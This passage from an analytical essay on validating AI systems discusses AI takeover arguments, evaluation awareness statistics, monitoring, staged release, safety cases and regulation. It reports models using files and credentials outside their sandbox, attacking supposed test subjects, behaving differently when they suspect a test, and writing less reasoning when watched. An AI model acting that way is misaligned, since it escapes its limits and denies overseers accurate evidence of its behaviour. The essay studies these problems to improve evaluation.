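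A cyclist's death is irreversible too, but people can still investigate it and change the software. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are concerned with a failure that leaves nobody to do so. They argue that researchers can experiment and correct their mistakes before an AI system is able to kill everyone, but that after that point their methods have to work on the first attempt, in conditions nobody has been able to test. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't fetch back when something breaks.

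The main reply is that, step by step, AI systems become more capable and people give them more power. If advanced systems tend to seize control when they can, somewhat weaker ones should sometimes try too early and fail, and their developers would notice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes an argument of this kind, based on experience with earlier models. This is one of the company's reasons for considering it very unlikely that its models have severe, undetected misalignment (aims at odds with what their developers intended) that affects all their behaviour. Others come from its training methods and its tests of the current models. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

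How much the earlier models show depends on what they would have done if the developer's methods were producing dangerous systems. Models too weak to gain anything from misbehaving would have behaved well in any case, so their good record is no evidence. Suppose instead that each of k models is capable enough to try something, but has a probability c of giving itself away. If all of them behave well, the odds that the methods are producing dangerous systems are multiplied by

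(1 − c)ᵏ

With c at 30%, five well-behaved models reduce the odds about sixfold, but one reduces them by less than a third. The calculation treats the models as independent, which overstates the evidence when one company trains and tests them all in similar ways. It also shows why Yudkowsky and Soares's case is stronger if capability jumps, because a large jump leaves few models in the range where a model could gain by misbehaving but would be easy to catch.

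The incidents of 2026 partly support the reply, since models misbehaved visibly before they could do irreparable harm. It is harder to know whether developers have then fixed the problem. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for its successor, Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The drop could be due to better training or to a better ability to recognise tests. According to XenoSpectrum, AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed about these two explanations in October, after newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the two organisations' investigations of the AISI incident.

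### How often models suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares it with the awareness of people in psychology experiments, who may act differently when they know they are in a study. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of an openly available language model, and the probe could distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts. The model's internal activity therefore contained information about whether a prompt came from a test, although this doesn't show that the model used it.

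*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. In January 2026 the testing organisation Apollo Research examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo found no flagrant misalignment, but the model voiced so much suspicion that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes this from Anthropic's documentation.

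AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI tested a version of the model with an alignment evaluation, which examines whether a model pursues the goals people intended. In 96% of runs, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's usual design, in which the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company and testers look for attempts to sabotage safety research.

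The 96% is the share of runs in which the possibility came up. It doesn't measure how likely the model thought it was, or whether the model acted differently as a result. Like Mythos 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Argon noticed its observers. It wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings.

Anthropic's own measure of Mythos 5.2 is stricter and gives a figure of 43%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains the method. An investigator examines each audit transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more, which means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped "a substantive choice". The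 figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

The two figures for Mythos 5.2 are compatible, because a model can consider that it may be in a test without basing any choice on that possibility. They also come from different sets of tests. Internal measurements matter because models don't always say when they suspect a test, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5.

### Does suspicion change behaviour?

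A model could suspect a test every time and still behave exactly as it would in real use. Suppose that it acts harmfully at rate g when it suspects a test and at rate h when it doesn't, and that tests otherwise resemble real use. If it suspects a test in a share s of tests and a share u of real jobs, then

harm rate in use − harm rate in tests = (s − u)(h − g)

The harm rate in tests differs from the rate in real use only if s differs from u and g differs from h. For example, suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs (s) and 10% of real jobs (u), and causes harm 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test (g) and 2% of the time when it doesn't (h). The tests then show harm in about 0.18% of runs, but the rate in real use is about 1.8%, ten times as high. If the model also suspected a test in 96% of real jobs, the two rates would be the same. AISI's 96% is an estimate of s only.

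It is not clear how well current models can tell a test from real use. The Claude models that broke into real systems had instructions saying they were in a simulation. Souly and colleagues study both how readily models raise the question unprompted and how well they can answer it, because a model that often suspects a test may still be bad at recognising one.

Experiments provide evidence on the second case, in which the system knows it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, one speaker describes removing a model's reasoning about being evaluated, after which covert misbehaviour increased. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. This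 doesn't by itself show that they behaved better or worse.

Suspecting a test can also make a system behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. If that belief caused the attacks, h would be lower than g and tests would exaggerate the danger. But the model also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The belief may therefore have been an excuse as much as a cause. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

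Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 runs but suspects a test in 960 of them. Unless we can assume the model behaves the same when it suspects a test, only the other 40 runs are evidence about h. They support an upper limit on h of about 7.5%, instead of the 0.3% that 1,000 runs would normally support. Even this may be too optimistic, because the situations that look least like tests may also offer the least opportunity for harm.

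AISI was similarly cautious about two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. Neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic accepts that Mythos 5.2's suspicions make its real-world behaviour harder to predict, but still rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, no one can work out a rate of harm in use from the test results.

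Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude may notice tests but should "behave as if the consequences may be real". If training achieved this completely, g and h would be equal and evaluation awareness would no longer matter. But to confirm this, developers would need evidence of how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test, and they lack that evidence.

### Other sources of evidence

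More realistic tests reduce s, which narrows the gap even if the model still behaves differently when it suspects a test. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment settings, using an open-source alignment-testing program as its base. If tests and real jobs look alike, a model that would misbehave only when unobserved also can't be confident that it is unobserved. But some opportunities are hard to simulate. Testers can give a simulated research assistant convincing files and colleagues, but they might need a real power grid to create a convincing chance to take one over.

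Observing a model in real use avoids the problem of artificial settings. Mythos 5.2 and the more widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so Fable's ordinary work provides evidence about both. This evidence is good for identifying common faults but weaker for predicting what the model would do with a rare opportunity for serious harm. Fable has additional safeguards that could prevent some of the behaviour researchers want to know about.

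Evidence from real use depends on people understanding what the model did. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy analysis, recommends that developers keep models' written reasoning readable, because much of what researchers know about models deliberately underperforming in tests comes from reading it. Reading models' reasoning may become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

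Researchers can also examine a model's internals for signs that it suspects a test. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how Anthropic looked for such signs when the model's output did not mention a suspicion, then studied the effect of suppressing them. In principle, this method estimates h directly, without a test realistic enough to pass for real use. It works only if researchers have found the right signs, and Apollo Research (2026) expects evaluation awareness to become harder to detect as models get better at concealing it.

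Suppressing the signs of suspicion in a model's internal activity may also make the model more careless in general, which would increase harmful actions for a reason unrelated to tests. Researchers can check for this by disturbing unrelated internal activity by the same amount and comparing the results. They still have to choose the test situations, so an estimate of h for sabotaging research is weak evidence of how the same model would treat a tenant.

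## Can monitoring and correction after release replace validation beforehand?

Developers often release an AI system before they have enough evidence about its outcomes, and collect more while people use it. They start with a small group of users, watch for harm, fix what they find, and then give more people access. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similarly cautious rollout, modelled on clinical trials, for studying how chatbots affect mental health. This approach works only if people can detect the harm, trace it to the system, stop it before it spreads, and reverse it. It doesn't require certainty or a complete world model.

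### How harm grows before anyone stops it

Suppose an update to a chatbot seriously harms a fraction r of its users each day. If N people use it, and the developer takes T days to notice the harm and withdraw the update, the number of people harmed is about

r × N × T

If r is one in a million and the chatbot has 100 million users, the update harms about 3,000 people in 30 days. Releasing it to only 1% of users first would reduce this to 30. Withdrawing it from everyone within about seven hours would have the same effect.

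A smaller first stage would harm fewer people but also provide less evidence. With 10,000 users, the expected number of cases in 30 days is only 0.3, so there is a 74% chance that nobody would be harmed and the update would then go to everyone. Even with a million users, the developer would have to distinguish 30 cases from all the illnesses with other causes. Choosing at random who gets the update first would help, because it would make the first stage a randomized trial.

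Delayed harm causes more trouble, because a release stage can reveal harm only if it lasts longer than the harm takes to appear. Suppose the harm takes 90 days to become visible, and the developer gives the update to a million people for 30 days, sees nothing wrong, and releases it to all 100 million. By the time the first cases appear, the full release has run for 60 days and harmed about 6,000 people, most of whom don't know it yet. Withdrawing the update protects future users but doesn't help those already harmed.

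Noticing a failure is also only the start. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, calculates the share of failures that monitoring stops as

d × t × c

where d is the share that people detect, t is the share of those that they act on in time, and c is the share of those that they contain. If each is 90%, monitoring stops 73% of failures. If nobody ever acts in time, even a perfect detector stops none. To conclude that harm falls by the same 73%, we must also assume that monitors are equally good at catching harmful and harmless failures. A monitor on the letting agent might easily catch rude messages and miss polite false ones, so it would prevent less harm than the formula suggests.

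### Collingridge's dilemma

When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980).

If 50 landlords in a city use AI letting agents, the council could ban the agents without much trouble, but nobody can say how they will affect rents. Ten years later, researchers may have measured the effect, but the firms that let flats without AI may have closed, in which case a ban would leave landlords with no one to do the work. In the formula for harm, T includes the time it takes to withdraw the system, so T can grow along with N.

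Collingridge didn't expect better forecasting to solve the problem. He advised people who know they are ignorant to prefer decisions whose mistakes they would discover quickly and could undo cheaply. The council could require AI letting agents to hand over a landlord's records in a form any other agent can use, and use human staff to let its own flats. These precautions cost money even if nothing goes wrong, and a company that pays for them may lose business to one that doesn't.

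People still have to predict which decisions will be hard to undo, but this is often easier than predicting the harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, the model's risks spread irreversibly. The developer can know that it won't be able to recall the copies even if it doesn't know what people will do with them.

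Srivastava applies a similar idea to single actions, which designers sort by how easy they are to reverse. For the letting agent, drafting a message has no outside effect. The agent can take down an advertisement automatically, and can recover a mistaken payment with some effort. It can't take back a tenant's new address after giving it to her violent former husband. Designers then choose a point on this scale from which every action needs human approval. The sorting depends on a world model too, because a tenant may give up her old flat before the agent takes down a false advertisement.

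### Safety cases

Staged release doesn't settle whether the first users should face the risk at all. Engineers in several industries answer this with a safety case, which consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. For the delivery robot, it might look like this:

- **Claim:** on mapped pavements in one city, the robot puts someone in hospital on fewer than one delivery in a million.
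- **Evidence:** the robot has made three million deliveries without such an injury, and has passed tests of its brakes.
- **Argument:** the deliveries were typical of future ones, the software hasn't changed, and the company learns of every serious injury.

Assessors then look for defeaters, which are reasons why the claim could be false even if the evidence is accurate. For example, it may never have snowed during the three million deliveries, or some people may have gone to hospital the next day without mentioning the robot. The company can respond by collecting more evidence, limiting the claim to days without snow, or stating the remaining doubt.

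A company that writes down the argument also knows what to monitor. If the argument depends on dry pavements, the robot should stay at the depot when it snows, even if it has never hurt anyone. The company can therefore correct some mistakes in its reasoning before anyone is hurt, which it couldn't do by counting injuries alone.

A serious criticism of safety cases is that the company with the most to gain usually writes them. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, warned NHTSA that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless someone independent assesses them. The company chooses the claim and the tests, and which defeaters to discuss. A reader can check the reasoning on the page but can't easily see what the company left out. Srivastava accepts a version of this criticism of R-BED, writing that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system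 if the tests were poor.

Independent review works well against deliberate omissions and wishful thinking, at least if the reviewers can run their own tests, but it is less effective against harms that neither the company nor the reviewers have thought of.

### Simple guards around an AI component

Nobody fully understands how a large neural network works, which is part of why it is hard to argue that an AI system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, propose to rely on the network as little as possible. They think that testing alone is insufficient for "anything more than everyday risks" and that Dalrymple and colleagues' proposals for guaranteed safe AI are speculative. They would instead surround the AI component with simpler systems that check its behaviour as it runs, including some conventional software that engineers understand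 thoroughly. Engineers have long used similar methods to put bought-in software of unknown quality into critical equipment.

With a guard,

P(harm) = P(AI component proposes a dangerous action) × P(guard misses it, given that it is dangerous)

If the robot's neural network proposes a dangerous action on one delivery in 1,000, and the guard misses one dangerous action in 10,000, harm occurs on one delivery in 10 million. By the zero-failure formula, showing this rate directly would take 30 million deliveries without harm. Testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 deliveries without a dangerous proposal and 30,000 dangerous proposals that the guard stops. Testers can produce those 30,000 proposals on purpose without putting anyone in danger.

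The saving depends on testers choosing dangerous actions like those the network proposes. If the guard uses the same camera as the network, both may miss a child in a dark coat. If most of the network's dangerous proposals come from such cases and the guard misses half of them, harm occurs on one delivery in 2,000.

Bloomfield and Rushby recognise that a guard for a self-driving car has to know where the other vehicles are, which is hard to determine without AI. They suggest combining different kinds of guard, restricting each system to very narrow operating domains, and placing still simpler guards around any guard that uses AI. They accept that developers also have to make the AI components more reliable.

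In *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), Barak Or, who runs the company STATE16, describes a failure in which every check relies on the same wrong information. In his example, a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a safety margin. A pallet blocks its view, so it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, but its out-of-date map shows more. A check on the instruction finds nothing malicious, the motor controller accepts the speed, and the robot drives on without an alarm. He wants a separate check on whether the robot's information is reliable enough for its next action. That would work here if the robot could detect that its map is old or its view is blocked.

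Guards on individual components can also miss harm that comes from how the components interact. Bloomfield and Rushby note that many failures in complex systems happen while each part is working as its designers required. The two landlords' agents, for example, could together halve the rent through a series of 1% price cuts that each pass every check.

### When the monitor reports nothing

When a monitor detects no problems, the system may be safe or the monitor may be measuring the wrong thing. Under R-BED, which Srivastava published in November 2026, evaluators give every claim about a system one of four statuses: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. If nobody is monitoring a route to harm, the absence of a signal leaves the claim unresolved. The system can't go into full use while a claim about a severe or irreversible harm is unresolved.

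Srivastava illustrates the rules with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Testers try 25 times to force through a refund above the permitted limit. Every attempt fails, but the 95% interval for the success rate reaches 13.7%. The evaluators had decided beforehand to accept at most 10%, so the claim that the agent can't exceed the limit is unresolved. Engineers then add a separate check on the company's server, and an independent team fails in all 60 of its attempts. The top of the interval falls to 6.0%, which is good enough for a small pilot.

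The pilot covers 5% of customer requests for 30 days. Srivastava stresses that the 5% cap only limits how many people the agent can affect. It doesn't make the agent safer for those people, so the evaluators also require the server check, which works whatever the AI model does. Full release stays blocked until there is evidence from real refunds.

R-BED also lists the parts of the system that each test result depends on, and a change to one of them can invalidate the result. In the example, a major change to the AI model invalidates the refund test result, but a small edit to the model's instructions doesn't invalidate any results. Developers therefore don't have to repeat every test after every update, although the rules don't cover many small edits that add up to a large change.

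Nobody has tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions, as Srivastava says. The rule about silence is sound, but evaluators can mark a claim as unresolved only if someone has written it down. If nobody suspects that the letting agent is steering families away from certain streets, nobody will list that claim as unresolved, so it won't delay the agent's release.

### What the law requires

None of three important sets of rules requires proof that outcomes in the world will be good. They require different mixtures of evidence before release and reports afterwards:

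| Rules | Before release | After release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Evidence that the system meets the Act's requirements | Monitoring, and reports of serious incidents | Most duties start on 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products |
| US rules on medical devices | Evidence about safety and effectiveness, often a comparison with an existing device | Reports of deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | In force |
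| UN rules on automated driving | A safety case, with tests and audits | Monitoring and reports | UN forum approved them in June 2026; the regulation for vehicle approvals is not yet in force |

The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems used in hiring, education and credit. The main duties for these systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to publish technical standards. Regulators will presume that a provider who meets the standards has complied with the corresponding duties, which is closer to verification than to validation.

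White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the duties in Chapter III. The duties to monitor systems and report incidents are in another chapter, but they also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably have little effect before the new dates. As passed in 2024, the Act requires a provider to report a serious incident once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadline is generally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident. This rule works better for a machine that crushes someone's hand than for a hiring system that rejects good candidates, because the candidates may never find out why they were rejected.

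American rules on medical devices are older and are not specific to AI. Most AI devices reach the market after their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, which usually doesn't require a trial like the Swedish one on breast screening. Afterwards, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Malfunction reports can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone. But if an AI tool overlooks a tumour, the patient's illness looks like ordinary cancer, so it may not occur to anyone to report the tool.

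The UN rules rely most on argument. In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved two texts, one of which is a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But the formal notice for this regulation, from the United Nations (2026), is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. It fails if more than a fifth of those countries object.

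The other text is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of it, and gives written notice if it can't. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), says the United States almost certainly won't copy it into American law.

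According to Sidley, the draft required manufacturers to argue in a safety case that their driving system is free from unreasonable risk. The draft set no numerical limits, though one clause states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which sounds like a demand for certainty. UN News reports that the system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. Consumer Reports objected that regulators can't enforce such a comparison without objective criteria for measuring it.

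Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles in use and report what they find. An American order already requires reports of the most severe crashes within five days and of less severe ones monthly, according to the Federal Register. Consumer Reports wants companies to report mileage as well. Monitoring itself is less advanced than the rules. In April, Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) described safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". The FIA, an international motoring federation, welcomed the UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as a beginning, not as "the definitive validation of this technology".

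### Where correction is enough

Correction after release can replace most validation beforehand when mistakes are minor and easy to notice. If a delivery robot crushes a parcel, the customer complains, the company pays for the damage, and engineers can change the software that night. They would learn little from months of extra testing that they couldn't learn faster from complaints.

Monitoring and correction after release can also work for more serious dangers if warning signs appear before anyone is harmed. Waymo's cars passed school buses, and the company recalled them before any had hit a child. But Waymo had collected years of evidence before it let those cars drive near schools without a human driver. When the first real failure may kill someone, correction can only limit further deaths, so the evidence that justifies exposing the first person to the risk has to come from before release.

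For irreversible or fast-spreading harm, monitoring may only record the damage. Bloomfield and Rushby write that recovering from failures does not directly apply to systems that are "too important to fail", including those with irreversible risks. They suggest using the same monitoring methods to detect near misses early enough to impose controls. That works only if near misses come before the disaster and people are willing to stop when they see them.

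Where neither testing nor correction is good enough, designers can still remove the system's ability to cause the harm. An AI letting agent could write advertisements and arrange viewings from its first day, because its owner can correct most mistakes in that work. It doesn't need tenants' new addresses for either job, so its designers can deny it access to them.
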